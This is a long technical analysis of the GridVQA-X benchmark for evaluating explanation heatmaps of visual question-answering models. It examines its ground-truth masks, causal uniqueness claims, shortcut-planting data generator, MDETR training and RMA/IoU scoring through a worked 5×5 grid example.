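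The program outputs separate masks for anchors, targets and distractors. The anchor mask covers (4,5) and (5,4), the target mask covers (1,1) and (2,3), and the distractor mask covers the other three objects. The ground-truth mask, which marks what an explanation should highlight, combines the anchor and target masks.

The masks depend on the question as well as the image. If the question ends after "blue circle", the answer changes to 3, the square at (2,5) becomes a target and the triangle becomes a distractor, even though the image is the same.

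Belsare and colleagues call the masks phrase masks. Here, "the blue circle" belongs to (4,5) and "the green triangle" to (5,4), which partly specifies which words should combine with which parts of the image. But no area of the image corresponds to "left of" or "above", the words that the shortcut ignores, so a mask cannot show whether an explainer gives them any credit.

The three kinds of mask in CLEVR-XAI would cover different objects in this scene. The strictest mask contains only the two anchors. The wider one adds the two target squares and so matches the GridVQA-X mask. The widest contains all seven objects if the question's program applies the two spatial relations before it filters by colour and shape. Arras and colleagues left the choice of mask open, whereas Belsare and colleagues claim to have proved that only the four-object mask is correct.

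### The claim that the mask is unique

Their argument is that changing a distractor leaves the answer unchanged. They write it as

P(y | do(o_d → o′_d)) = P(y)

Here y is the answer, o_d is a distractor, and do(o_d → o′_d) means replacing that distractor with something else while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. The paper's reason is that the question refers only to anchors and targets, and it concludes that these objects are the unique causal explanation. The paper gives the equation for adversarial distractors. The accompanying data page, *GridVQA-X Datasets*, extends it to all distractors, with a causal effect of "exactly zero".

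The paper does not try the claim out on individual scenes, but the worked example is enough to test it.

| Change to a distractor | Answer (originally 2) |
|---|---|
| Remove the pentagon | 2 |
| Recolour the pentagon red | 2 |
| Turn the pentagon into a red square | 3 |
| Move the red square from (5,2) to (3,1) | 3 |
| Turn the red square at (2,5) into a second blue circle | 2 or 1, depending on which circle is meant |

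The equation fails in the last three rows. The rule searches the whole scene for red squares in the right place, and a distractor is an object that doesn't match, so changing it can turn it into a target. Belsare and colleagues reason as if the targets were fixed. Their claim holds only for changes that create neither a new target nor a second anchor.

The question type determines which changes those are. If a question asks only about colour or only about shape, changing the other attribute cannot matter. A single change is least likely to matter in a mixed question, because an object that differs from the target in both colour and shape needs both to change to match it. Removing a distractor is safe for every question type.

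That last fact means much of the claim still holds, since many explainers work by hiding parts of the input. But it doesn't help with the anchors, because the worked question has no answer without a blue circle. To see the circle's effect, we have to move it instead. If we move it to (2,4), only the square at (1,1) is both left of the circle and above the triangle, so the answer falls to 1. Moving it up its column to (4,1) doesn't change the answer, because only its column matters.

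### Whether the four objects are enough

The test so far checks whether distractors matter. A second test can check whether the anchors and targets are enough to produce the answer. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) defines a sufficiency test that keeps the pixels of the explanation and masks everything else.

The four objects in the mask, two anchors and two targets, pass the sufficiency test because they still give the answer 2 on an otherwise empty grid. But this is little evidence about the answer in fuller scenes, because adding objects can change it. Adding pixels can change a trained image classifier's label in the same way. In an example from the paper, a classifier gives the label "ladybug" to a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug, but changes the label to a young newt when 20 more pixels from the same photograph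 are added.

*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) uses a stricter definition, in which a sufficient cause must guarantee the outcome in every possible context and contain nothing superfluous. The four objects are not enough by this standard, because if they stay put and everything else may vary, they guarantee only that the answer is at least 2. To guarantee exactly 2, the explanation must also include the fact that none of the other seven cells in the top left block (one holds the pentagon and six are empty) contains a red square.

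This complicates scoring, because a model that answers correctly has to respond to a red square wherever one might appear in that block. An explainer that assigns some credit to the empty cells might therefore describe the model accurately, even though all of that credit would fall outside the mask.

Chockler and Halpern also define an explanation relative to a set of contexts, which the person asking can restrict. One way to repair the uniqueness claim for counting questions is to allow only the original scene and scenes made by deleting objects from it. Keeping the two anchors and two targets then guarantees the answer 2. No set that omits one of them does, because the omitted object might be deleted, so the mask is the unique smallest explanation. This uniqueness depends on the restriction to deletions, which the paper's equation lacks because it allows any change to a distractor.

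### Existence questions with several targets

Even with this restriction, the claim fails for some existence questions. If the worked question becomes "Is there any red square left of the blue circle and above the green triangle?", the answer is yes and stays yes unless both target squares are deleted. The anchors together with either the square at (1,1) or the square at (2,3) are enough to guarantee a yes. There are therefore two smallest explanations, and the mask matches neither because it covers both squares.

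The same situation arises in Chockler and Halpern's work on causation, in an example where two arsonists each drop a match in a forest so dry that one match would burn it down. Neither match made the difference, since the forest would have burnt without it. Under their definition, the actual cause is the two matches together, because both would have to change for the forest to survive. In the grid, the actual cause is likewise the two red squares together.

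There is therefore a good argument for marking both targets if the aim is to show what would have to change for the answer to be no. But a model that stopped at the first suitable red square would use only that one. An explainer that highlighted only that square would be right about the model but miss half of the target mask.

Belsare and colleagues hold that switching from counting to existence questions leaves the underlying causal graph unchanged. The same objects can affect the answer to both kinds of question, but in different ways. Removing any target lowers the count by one, but it changes the answer to an existence question only if that target is the last one left. Comparison questions behave similarly. With five red circles and two blue pentagons, deleting any two circles still leaves more circles than pentagons.

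How often this problem arises depends on how many targets the existence scenes contain. When discussing their results, Belsare and colleagues mention "the single true target" of existence questions. If every scene where the answer is yes contains only one target, the problem does not arise for existence questions, but their published algorithm has no step that ensures this.

### Questions with the answer "no"

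When the answer to an existence question is no, the scene has no target object to mark. In *CLEVR* (2016), the last step of an existence question's program returns yes if the set of objects it receives is non-empty and no if it is empty. GridVQA-X has no counting questions with the answer 0, which would also lack a target, but about half of its existence questions have the answer no and therefore no target.

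If the two targets are deleted from the worked scene, the question still has two anchors, so a mask of anchors and targets would contain just the circle and the triangle. An attribute-only question such as "Is there any green circle?" has no anchors, so without a target the mask would be empty and every heatmap would score zero, however good it was.

Neither the paper nor the dataset page gives a rule for these cases. The algorithm returns masks for anchors, targets and distractors in the same way for every question. The published scores suggest that Belsare and colleagues avoided counting empty masks as failures. On attribute-only existence questions in sparse scenes, MultiSHAP, an explainer that assigns credit to pairs of image patches and words, reached an average IoU of 73% on the model trained without the shortcut. If half of those questions had empty masks and scored zero, the average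 could not have exceeded 50%. The evaluation may have left out the questions with the answer no, their masks may contain something else, or the scored questions may have been less evenly split between yes and no than the dataset as a whole.

The wider mask in CLEVR-XAI avoids empty results by using the last non-empty set of objects, but it too depends on the order of steps in the question's program. In the worked scene without its targets, if the program applies the spatial relations first, that set contains only the yellow pentagon, the one object remaining in the top left block. If the program first selects red squares and then checks which are left of the circle, the set contains only the red square at (2,5).

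Chockler and Halpern argue that their definition of explanation can handle absence, as when a classifier finds no tumour in a scan, with essentially no change. Their definition suggests a better mask for the grid. The positions of the two anchors and the lack of a red square in any of the nine cells in the overlap guarantee that the answer is no, so the mask should cover the anchors and the whole overlap, including its empty cells. This would be easy to add because the program already computes the overlap to place the targets.

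By the same reasoning, the mask for an attribute-only question covers the entire grid, since a green circle anywhere would change the answer. Every heatmap would then get a perfect RMA, whether or not it is a good explanation, because all its attribution would fall inside the mask. The simplest solution is to leave these questions out of the scoring.

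## Removing shortcuts from one dataset and planting one in the other

A mask of anchors and targets is the right explanation only for a model that uses the anchors. Belsare and colleagues try to train one model that uses the anchors and one that doesn't by controlling which shortcuts work on the training data. They define a shortcut as a rule that uses some but not all of the features a question requires and whose mutual information with the answer exceeds chance. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent.

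By this definition, the pure dataset still contains shortcuts. The answer to "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" can't be higher than the number of red squares in the scene. The generator also adds at least one red square that is not left of the circle, and counting questions never have the answer 0, so a scene with two red squares must have the answer 1. The pure dataset is still useful in a narrower way, because a model that simply reports the number of red squares will usually be wrong.

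### The four families

Belsare and colleagues group shortcuts into four families, according to what the model ignores.

A model that relies on an answer prior ignores the image and gives the most common answer. *Ask, Attend and Answer* (2015), a study of attention in visual question answering, includes a synthetic task that rewards this. Each image had four questions asking whether a red square was on the top, bottom, left or right of a cat. One answer was yes and three were no, so a model that always answered no would score 75%. In GridVQA-X, yes and no are about equally common. Counts are harder to balance because few cells satisfy several spatial relations at once, which keeps the answers to deep questions low. The shortcut dataset has almost the same distribution of answers as the pure one, so a prior would work about equally well on both.

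A model using the bag-of-words shortcut ignores the spatial relation. The pure dataset includes adversarial distractors that make this shortcut fail. The shortcut dataset has no such distractors, so the number of matching objects always equals the answer.

A model that relies on visual majority ignores the question. It might associate a certain colour with a certain answer, which the generator discourages by drawing colours, shapes and directions uniformly at random. Or it might count whichever type of object is most common. In the shortcut dataset, and for attribute-only questions in the pure one, the generator chooses with equal probability whether the target's type is the most common or another type outnumbers it. In the pure dataset's spatial questions, the adversarial distractors usually make the target's type the most common, but they also raise its total above the correct answer.

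The last family, which Belsare and colleagues call logical decomposition, covers models that check some of the spatial relations and ignore the rest. Such partial checking is easy to miss when a program builds the data. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that checks whether a model can guess an answer from the question alone and whether answers given with the image agree. In one example about the positions of two road signs, the second check accepts answers that give only part of the relation, "below", and some answers contain that part even without the image. The pure dataset guards against ignored relations by placing an adversarial distractor for each anchor, whereas in the shortcut dataset a model can ignore any anchor and still answer correctly.

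### The confuser region

To expose a model that ignores one anchor, a distractor must satisfy all the other relations. A red square that violates every relation would expose a bag-of-words model, but not a model that checks two of the three relations. The generator therefore needs a separate region for each anchor.

Suppose a question has M anchors, and Vᵢ is the valid region of anchor i. A model that drops anchor k searches the overlap of the other valid regions instead of V_target, the overlap of them all:

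V₋ₖ = ⋂ᵢ≠ₖ Vᵢ

The confuser region of anchor k is the part of that area where the relation to k fails:

Cₖ = V₋ₖ \ Vₖ

The backslash means "without the cells of". With only one anchor, no other relation restricts the search, so C₁ is every cell outside V₁.

If an object in Cₖ has the target's attributes, a model that drops anchor k counts at least one object too many. Every cell in V_target is also in V₋ₖ, so the model finds all the true targets. The only additional objects it finds are those with the target's attributes in the rest of V₋ₖ, which is exactly Cₖ because V_target = V₋ₖ ∩ Vₖ.

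The same object also makes cruder shortcuts fail. It violates only the relation to anchor k, so any model that ignores k will count it, even if the model also ignores other relations. The bag-of-words shortcut ignores every anchor, so a single object in any confuser region makes it overcount.

In the worked scene, the question is about red squares left of the blue circle and above the green triangle. The circle's confuser region is the six cells in the top right, which are above the triangle but not left of the circle, and it contains the red square at (5,2). The triangle's confuser region is the six cells in the bottom left, and it contains the red square at (2,5).

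To turn this into a scene for the shortcut dataset, we can recolour those two squares, making the first purple and the second orange.

| What the model counts | Pure scene | After recolouring |
|---|---|---|
| Red squares that satisfy both relations | 2 | 2 |
| Red squares above the triangle, ignoring the circle | 3 | 2 |
| Red squares left of the circle, ignoring the triangle | 3 | 2 |
| All red squares | 4 | 2 |
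| The most common type of object | 4 | 2 |

### How the generator builds the two datasets

The generator draws the question and places the anchors and targets the same way for both datasets. The datasets differ only in how it adds the distractors.

For a spatial question in the pure dataset, the generator computes each anchor's confuser region in turn. If the region isn't empty, the generator puts one object with the target's attributes in a random cell there. It then adds filler objects until the scene is dense enough. Each time it adds one, there is a 75% chance that it puts another target-like object in the confuser region of a randomly chosen anchor. Dense scenes can therefore contain many more adversarial distractors than the question has anchors.

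Placing the distractor directly is more efficient than generating scenes at random and discarding those without a suitable one. *CLEVR* had to search for acceptable questions about its finished scenes, because most combinations of values gave questions that were ambiguous or referred unnecessarily to another object.

For the shortcut dataset, Belsare and colleagues say that the generator adds distractors until the number of objects with the target's attributes equals the answer. The answer is already the number of targets, so this step should add nothing. *GridVQA-X Datasets* states more clearly that no object with the target's attributes lies outside the valid region. Random objects of other types then fill the scene.

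*CLEVR* rejects a question such as "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" as degenerate if the scene contains only one cube, because the sphere is then unnecessary. By that standard, every spatial question in the shortcut dataset is deliberately degenerate. The training data still don't force a model to use the shortcut and ignore the relation, since checking both relations gives the right answer every time, as does checking only one. But a model may prefer the shortcut because it is simpler.

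### How often the shortcuts succeed

Belsare and colleagues ran several of these rules on the generated data. The table also includes the score a model would get on one group of counting questions by always giving the most common answer.

| Rule | Questions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer 1 | Pure dataset: mixed counting, depth 3, sparse | 37.2% |
| Count all matching objects | Shortcut dataset | 100% |
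| Count all matching objects | Pure dataset | 36.07% |
| Use the most common type of object | Average over the groups they evaluated | about 44% |
| Drop the first anchor | Pure dataset: mixed counting, depth 2, dense | 16.40% |
| Drop the second anchor | Pure dataset: mixed counting, depth 2, dense | 16.87% |

The contrast between 100% and 36.07% is good evidence that the generator plants the bag-of-words shortcut in one dataset and largely removes it from the other. Belsare and colleagues also conclude that a model "mathematically cannot converge" on the pure dataset without combining image and text to check spatial relations, but the figures don't support that. These rules fail too often to explain high accuracy, but the figures don't rule out other rules doing better.

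The 37.2% is what a model gets by giving the same answer to every question in the group. A model that reads the question but ignores the image can do better if the wording gives clues, although Belsare and colleagues treat 37.2% as a ceiling for models that ignore the image. On *CLEVR*'s counting questions, always giving the most common answer for the question type scored 35%, while a network that read the question without seeing the image scored 42%. On existence questions the figures were 50% and 60%, possibly because questions with longer descriptions were more likely to have the answer no.

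Direction words could be a similar clue in GridVQA-X. On a 5×5 grid, a question about objects left of two anchors can leave up to four valid columns, while one about objects left of one anchor and right of another can leave at most three, so the first allows higher counts. Finding out how much a model could gain from this would require an experiment, because the answer distribution alone isn't enough to tell.

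### Why existence questions are harder to protect

A model that overcounts because it mistakes adversarial distractors for targets always gets a counting question wrong, but it gets an existence question wrong only when there are no real targets. If there is at least one, yes is still the correct answer.

In the worked scene, both dropped-anchor rules and the bag-of-words shortcut correctly answer yes to "Is there any red square left of the blue circle and above the green triangle?" They answer incorrectly only after we delete the two targets and leave the two distractors. If yes and no were equally common and every confuser region contained a distractor, all these rules would be right about half the time. According to the proof, a model that drops an anchor overcounts, predicts incorrectly and so incurs a training loss, but on existence questions its prediction is wrong only in scenes where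 the answer is no.

This also makes the 36.07% average hard to interpret. If every spatial question had a distractor in the right place, the bag-of-words shortcut would score 0% on spatial counting and about 50% on spatial existence, which averages to 25% if the two types are equally common. The reported average could be higher because it includes attribute-only questions, where matching attributes is the correct rule, or because some scenes lack the required distractors. Separate rates for each question type would help distinguish these explanations.

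Checking each question's answer can remove one shortcut but introduce another. *CLEVR_HYP* (2021) contains questions about what a scene would look like after an action described in text. It keeps a question only if the correct answer differs from the answer for the unchanged image, so a model that ignores the action can't answer correctly. A similar check on the spatial existence questions in GridVQA-X would keep only those whose correct answer differs from the bag-of-words answer. Those all have the answer no, so a model could score 100% by always saying no.

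The generator cannot push the bag-of-words shortcut's accuracy far below 50% on existence questions without making one answer much more common than the other. An even split between yes and no is a sensible compromise, but it makes each existence question weaker evidence of which rule a model follows than a counting question would be. Counting questions avoid this trade-off because the correct count can vary while the shortcut's count stays too high.

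### When a confuser region is empty

The theorem requires a target-like object in the confuser region, and the generator can't place one if the region has no cells. This can happen when two relations point in the same direction. Suppose the worked question asked for red squares left of the blue circle and left of the green triangle. The circle is in column 4 and the triangle in column 5, so anything left of the circle is also left of the triangle. No cell satisfies the first relation and violates the second. A model can ignore the triangle and still get the right count, whatever other objects the scene contains.

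When a distractor lies in an anchor's confuser region, dropping that anchor fails on every counting question, so the theorem predicts a success rate of 0%. The measured rates were 16.40% and 16.87%, which suggests that about one scene in six has no suitable distractor for the dropped anchor.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose the grid is 5×5 and the generator draws each relation independently from left, right, above and below. Two relations then point in the same direction a quarter of the time. If both are "left of", both anchors must be somewhere in columns 2 to 5, which contain 20 cells. Once the first anchor is in place, 19 cells remain for the second. The second is in the same column with probability 4/19, and farther right with probability 7.5/19. In either case its relation adds nothing. The chance that a given anchor is redundant is therefore

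¼ × (4/19 + 7.5/19) ≈ 0.15

This is close to the measured rates, although the real generator may place anchors differently. If the explanation is right, rejecting questions with an empty confuser region would be a simple fix.

*CLEVR* defines a question's effective question as the shortest version of its program that gives the same answer on the scene. The question about the circle and the triangle has two anchors, but its effective question has only one. *CLEVR* found that the models' accuracy on questions about an object's attributes fell as the effective question got longer, while the length of the original question made no apparent difference. In GridVQA-X, the stated depth may likewise overstate how many relations a model has to check.

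Redundant anchors also make the ground-truth mask less reliable, because it covers every anchor in the question, including any the model didn't use. A model that compares the circle and the triangle, finds that the circle is farther left, and then answers from the circle alone has still used both objects. Another model could give the same answer without using the triangle. A heatmap that doesn't highlight the triangle would be right for the second model but would miss part of the mask.

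### Shortcuts outside the four families

The defence against the listed shortcuts may create another one. In the worked scene, a model could count all four red squares, subtract the number of anchors, and get the correct answer, 2, without checking any positions. This works whenever the scene has exactly one adversarial distractor per anchor. Adding filler objects breaks the pattern, but sparse scenes have little room for them. On a 5×5 grid, a density of 0.3 means seven or eight objects. At depth 3, three anchors and three adversarial distractors leave room for only one or two others, at least one of which is a target in a counting question.

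*CLEVR* notes that a model may use absolute position as a shortcut, finding the cube "in front of" a sphere by looking in the front half of the image instead of using the sphere's position. To identify such questions, the paper changes the spatial steps of each program to return every object in the corresponding half of the image. If the answer stays the same, the question doesn't require a comparison with the reference object. Excluding these questions significantly lowered the strongest tested model's accuracy on questions about an object's attributes.

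The worked scene has the same weakness. A model that always takes "left" to mean the first three columns and "above" to mean the first three rows would count the two targets, avoid both adversarial distractors and give the right answer without locating either anchor. Moving the circle to (2,4) exposes the error, because the correct answer falls to 1 while the model still answers 2. This rule should fail often across many scenes because the anchors' positions vary, but none of the published success rates measures it.

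In sparse depth-1 counting questions that specify only colour, the target's colour is the most common in 99.36% of pure scenes. A model could therefore find the most common colour in the image and count only the objects of that colour that satisfy the relation. It would need the anchor and the direction from the question, but not the target's colour, and it would be right at least 99.36% of the time on these questions. Belsare and colleagues use the same figure to argue that counting the most common colour fails, because the count includes objects on the wrong side of the anchor, but this rule would exclude those objects.

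If a model worked this way, an explainer that gave no credit to the word "red" would be faithful, even though "red" is essential to the question. The attribute-only questions partly guard against this, because their target's type is often not the most common one. A model trained on all question types therefore has to learn to use the colour word on some questions, but it might still ignore the word on others.

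The pure model's scores are near-perfect, so it can't be using a single rule that often fails, such as the absolute-position rule. The scores are weaker evidence against a rule that succeeds 99% of the time, or against a model that switches between rules depending on the scene.

A more systematic search would train a separate model on only part of the input and test how well it does. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, use this approach to find shortcuts that work without the image. They split a benchmark's questions into several groups, usually five, train a text-only language model on all but one, and test it on the remaining one. They repeat this for each group and compare the results with the model's score before training.

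The training raised the score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos, and by 13.1 on CV-Bench, which tests visual skills such as judging depth. Both use questions generated from templates, as GridVQA-X does. More than half of the answers to VSI-Bench's counting questions are "2", and in CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the nearer object in 60 of 64 cases.

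Testing an untrained model without the image can miss such patterns. Before training, Brown and colleagues' language model scored 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2% on MMStar, whose designers selected questions that require vision. After training, its score rose by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

Training and test questions from the same generator also share regularities. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 additional questions made with VSI-Bench's templates, its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it. A high score on new scenes from the training generator therefore does not rule out a shortcut.

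Discarding the exposed questions only partly solves the problem. Brown and colleagues point out that removing questions changes which of the remaining ones are predictable and can introduce new patterns, so they repeat the test after each round. The designers of a scene generator can instead change the source of a pattern and produce new data.

Their text-only test would show whether direction words predict counts in GridVQA-X, but it would miss shortcuts that need the image, namely subtraction, absolute position and the most-common-colour rule. To search for those, researchers could train other models on incomplete inputs, such as the full scene with the target's colour missing from the question, or the full question with the anchors erased from the scene. If one of these models scored well, most questions could be answered correctly without the missing information, even if the shortcut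 belonged to none of the four families.

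## Training the paired models and deriving what a faithful explanation should show

Planting or removing a shortcut in the training data changes which rules work on that data, but it does not determine which rule a model learns, so Belsare and colleagues had to check the trained models themselves. Both models are copies of MDETR, a network that finds the objects a text describes, with one trained on the pure dataset and the other on the shortcut dataset.

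### Boxes first, then answers

*MDETR* (Kamath, Singh and colleagues, 2021) presents an object detector that takes free-form text along with an image and boxes only the objects the text refers to, whereas an ordinary detector boxes everything that belongs to a fixed list of categories. For the question "What is the color of the cube in front of the small cylinder?", they trained it to box only that cube and that cylinder.

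A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of vectors, and a language model turns each word into a vector. A transformer then processes the image and word vectors as a single sequence, in which every element can draw on every other. A second transformer starts from a fixed number of learned slots. Each slot gathers information from the sequence and outputs either a box or "no object". For question answering, Kamath and colleagues added slots that output an answer instead of a box.

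Belsare and colleagues train their models in two phases. In the first, the model learns to find the objects, and its errors cost

L_ground = λ_L1 · L₁ + λ_giou · L_giou

where the two λ values set the weight of each term. L₁ adds up the absolute errors in a box's coordinates. L_giou uses generalised IoU. Plain IoU is zero for any two boxes that do not overlap, so it does not distinguish a near miss from a distant one. Generalised IoU subtracts the empty share of the smallest rectangle that encloses both boxes. Suppose each box is one cell wide and the predicted box is two columns away from the true one. The enclosing rectangle is three cells long and one of them is empty, so the score is 0 − 1/3. If the predicted box is four columns away, three of five cells are empty and the score is −3/5. The loss is one minus the score, so the nearer miss costs less.

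Kamath and colleagues also used two losses that tie boxes to words. One trains each slot to point to the words that describe its object, and the other makes the vectors of an object and its words similar. On CLEVR, removing either loss lowered average precision, a measure of detection quality, from 99.0 to 87.7 in one case and 83.2 in the other. The weakened networks responded to only some of the attributes in the text. A network that boxed every object and ignored the text would score about 60. The formula in GridVQA-X contains neither loss, but its pure model tells colours and shapes apart almost perfectly, so the formula is probably abbreviated.

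In the second phase, the model learns to answer. Its loss on a question is

L_QA = −w_c · log P(y_c)

where P(y_c) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer c. The weight w_c is inversely proportional to how often c is the correct answer in the current batch of training questions. If a batch contains thirty questions with the answer 1 and ten with the answer 3, an equally bad mistake costs three times as much on a 3. Belsare and colleagues added the weights because models often settled for the most common answer when a question had several anchors.

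On CLEVR, Kamath and colleagues' network reached 99.7% accuracy when it learned boxes first and 68.2% when it did not. In GridVQA-X, learning boxes may also teach the model the rule. If only anchors and true targets get boxes, a model trained on the pure dataset has to apply the spatial relation before it answers any questions. On the shortcut dataset, every red square in a question about red squares is a target, so the model can find the targets without using the relation. But if the anchors have boxes there too, as the reference objects did in the CLEVR training, the shortcut model learns to find the blue circle even if it does not use the circle to answer.

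Belsare and colleagues state that the models have the same architecture and loss functions and differ only in their data. In their appendix, however, they attribute the models' different behaviour partly to "modulating the grounding loss". If they adjusted that loss differently for each model, the data were not the only difference. That would make it harder to establish what caused the shortcut, but an explainer can still be tested on two models that follow different rules, whatever the cause.

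### How the shortcut model fails

The shortcut model scores 100% on its own dataset and 49% in the cross-evaluation, which runs it on the pure dataset. The pure model scores 100% in 37 of the 38 groups of questions and 98% in the other. Averaging the shortcut model's results by question type, with equal weight for each group, shows which types it gets wrong.

| Questions in the pure dataset | Groups | Shortcut model's average | Lowest and highest group |
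|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute-only | 4 | 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Comparison | 6 | 94% | 80%, 100% |
| Spatial counting, sparse scenes | 7 | 20% | 8%, 36% |
| Spatial counting, dense scenes | 7 | 3% | 0%, 6% |
| Spatial existence | 14 | 53% | 46%, 62% |

The overall 49% therefore mixes questions on which ignoring the relation does no harm with questions on which it usually leads to a wrong answer. The average on the spatial questions alone is 32%.

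The most informative results are on sparse mixed counting questions, where the shortcut model scores 8% at depth 2 and 14% at depth 3. Always answering 1 would score about 37% at depth 3, so the model isn't just giving a common answer. Its perfect score on attribute-only questions shows that it can still find and count objects in the pure dataset's scenes. Together, these results are strong evidence that the adversarial distractors mislead it.

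The existence questions add little, because the bag-of-words shortcut should be right on about half of them, and so should guessing.

Belsare and colleagues conclude that the model "operates entirely on" the bag-of-words shortcut, but some of their figures do not fit that conclusion. At depth 1, a scene always has room for an adversarial distractor, because the rest of the anchor's own column or row lies outside the valid region. A model that counted every matching object should therefore get all of these counting questions wrong. In sparse scenes, the shortcut model correctly answers 36% of the mixed questions, 32% of the shape-only questions and 18% of the colour-only questions. Some scenes may lack their distractor, the model may miscount and reach the right number by luck, or it may make some use of position.

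Accuracy cannot distinguish these possibilities because it records only whether an answer was wrong. Comparing each answer with the number of matching objects in the scene would be a better check. On the worked pure scene, an answer of 4 would suggest the bag-of-words shortcut, while an answer of 3 would suggest a different rule, such as ignoring only one anchor.

The two models differ little on comparison questions, because these contain no relation for the shortcut model to ignore. That model's lowest score on them, 80% in dense scenes at depth 3, must have some other cause, perhaps that the two datasets arrange these scenes differently. Comparison and attribute-only questions make up ten of the 38 groups, and a faithful explainer should find little difference between the models in these ten. Averaging an explainer's results over all 38 groups dilutes any difference it finds in the other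 28.

### What a perfect score leaves open

The test of the pure model may be too small to exclude a rule that rarely fails. Every published accuracy is an even percentage, which would fit 50 questions per group. The most-common-colour rule, for example, works in at least 99.36% of the sparse depth-1 colour-only counting scenes. A rule with a 99.36% success rate has about a 73% chance (0.9936⁵⁰) of getting all 50 questions right.

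This architecture has previously reached a near-perfect score by relying on a shortcut. Kamath and colleagues trained MDETR on CLEVR scenes in which cubes had four of the eight colours and cylinders had the other four. It scored 99.8% on new scenes with the same pairings and 76.7% when the cubes and cylinders swapped colours. On questions about an object's shape, accuracy fell from 99.98% to 34.68%, so the network had learned to infer shape from colour. GridVQA-X draws colour and shape independently, which removes that shortcut.

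Two models can answer correctly on every possible scene but use different methods, so even a perfect score would not show how a model computes its answers. One model might locate the circle and the triangle, work out the region that satisfies both relations, and count the red squares there. The other might count all the red squares and subtract the number that violate either relation.

The boxes show part of the pure model's route, namely whether it locates the anchors and rejects the adversarial distractors. But the answer comes from a different slot, which may not use the same information. When Kamath and colleagues replaced their separate outputs for different question types with a single one, accuracy on CLEVR fell from 99.7% to 90.1%, while detection stayed at 99.0. Correct boxes therefore don't guarantee that the model uses them well, or at all, when it answers.

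Answering this question requires changing the network's internal activity, which Belsare and colleagues do not report doing. One suitable technique is activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another. In the worked scene, moving the blue circle from (4,5) to (2,4) changes the correct answer from 2 to 1, because the red square at (2,3) is no longer left of the circle. Researchers could run the pure model on both versions, then rerun it on the original, replacing the vectors at the circle's old and new cells with those from the second version. If the answer changes to 1, information at those cells affects the answer.

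Repeating this at successive layers would show where the comparison takes place. In an early layer, copying the vector of the square at (2,3) should have no effect, since the square looks the same in both versions. If copying it in a later layer changes the answer to 1, the square's vector at that layer already contains the result of comparing the square with the circle.

Researchers could also block the answer slot from using information in the box slots. If accuracy does not drop, the answers do not depend on the slots that produce the boxes. For the shortcut model, researchers mainly need to test whether altering the anchors' vectors affects the answer at all, since the model may have learned to find the anchors in the first training phase. All these edits can put a network into states that no real input produces, so researchers need to compare any change in the answer with the effect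 of equally large edits at unrelated cells.

### Scoring a heatmap against a mask

Belsare and colleagues evaluate heatmaps in three scenarios: the pure model on the pure dataset, the shortcut model on the shortcut dataset, and the shortcut model on the pure dataset. In each, they compare the heatmap with the masks by relevance mass accuracy and by IoU. If h_p is the attribution of pixel p and M is a mask, then

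RMA = Σ_{p in M} |h_p| / Σ_{all p} |h_p|

Arras and colleagues defined the score for heatmaps with only positive values. Taking absolute values extends it to heatmaps with negative values, but hides whether an object raised or lowered the model's output.

IoU requires a decision about which pixels count as highlighted. Belsare and colleagues make it with Otsu's method, a standard way to split an image into dark and bright pixels. It tries every threshold t and keeps the one that maximises

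w₀(t) · w₁(t) · (μ₀(t) − μ₁(t))²

Here w₀ and w₁ are the shares of pixels below and above the threshold, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the average values of the two sets. IoU then measures the overlap between the pixels above the chosen threshold and the mask.

The two scores can differ even when a heatmap puts all its attribution in the right places. Treat each cell of the worked scene as one pixel, and suppose a heatmap gives 0.4 to each target, 0.1 to each anchor and 0 to the other 21 cells. Its RMA against the combined mask of anchors and targets is 1. Otsu's method uses the threshold with the largest between-class variance, which is 0.0084 for a threshold between 0 and 0.1 and 0.0113 for one between 0.1 and 0.4. The higher threshold leaves only the two targets highlighted, so the IoU is 2/4, or 0.5, although the lower attribution to the anchors may be correct.

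### Ideal scores on the worked scene

Suppose a faithful heatmap gives equal attribution to each object the model uses and none to anything else. The pure model uses the two anchors and the two targets, so each gets a quarter of the attribution. On the same scene, the shortcut model uses all four red squares, two of which are adversarial distractors. In the recoloured scene from the shortcut dataset, only the two targets are still red, so each gets half.

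| | Anchors | Targets | Adversarial distractors | RMA, combined mask | IoU, combined mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure model, pure scene | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shortcut model, recoloured scene | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut model, pure scene | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

A perfect explainer would score an RMA of 1.0 on the combined mask for both models when each runs on its own dataset, so equal scores in those two scenarios are not evidence that an explainer missed the shortcut. The ideal IoU differs between the models, but it is an unreliable way to detect a missed shortcut because the shortcut model's ideal IoU of 0.5 is also what the pure model got from the heatmap that gave less attribution to the anchors.

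Two comparisons distinguish the models. The share of attribution on the anchors is 0.5 for the pure model and 0 for the shortcut model in either scene. In the cross-evaluation, where both models are given the same pure scene, the RMA on the combined mask is 1.0 for the pure model and 0.5 for the shortcut model.

Belsare and colleagues expect the cross-evaluation to show less importance on both the targets and the anchors, but in the worked scene the targets' share doesn't change. With A anchors, T targets and D adversarial distractors, that share is T/(A + T) for the pure model and T/(T + D) for the shortcut model. The two are equal when there is one adversarial distractor per anchor, the minimum the generator aims for. The targets' share falls only when D exceeds A, as in many dense scenes.

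The anchors' ideal share also varies by scene. With one anchor and five targets it is only 1/6, so an explainer could give the anchor no attribution and still place most of its attribution correctly. It would even keep an RMA of 1.0 on the combined mask. A fair test would calculate the ideal share for each scene and compare the heatmap with that.

On the shortcut dataset, Belsare and colleagues also want to see whether explainers give less importance to the direction words. Image heatmaps don't cover those words, so checking this requires computing attributions for the words, or for pairs of words and image regions, and scoring those attributions.

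### When a distractor earns credit

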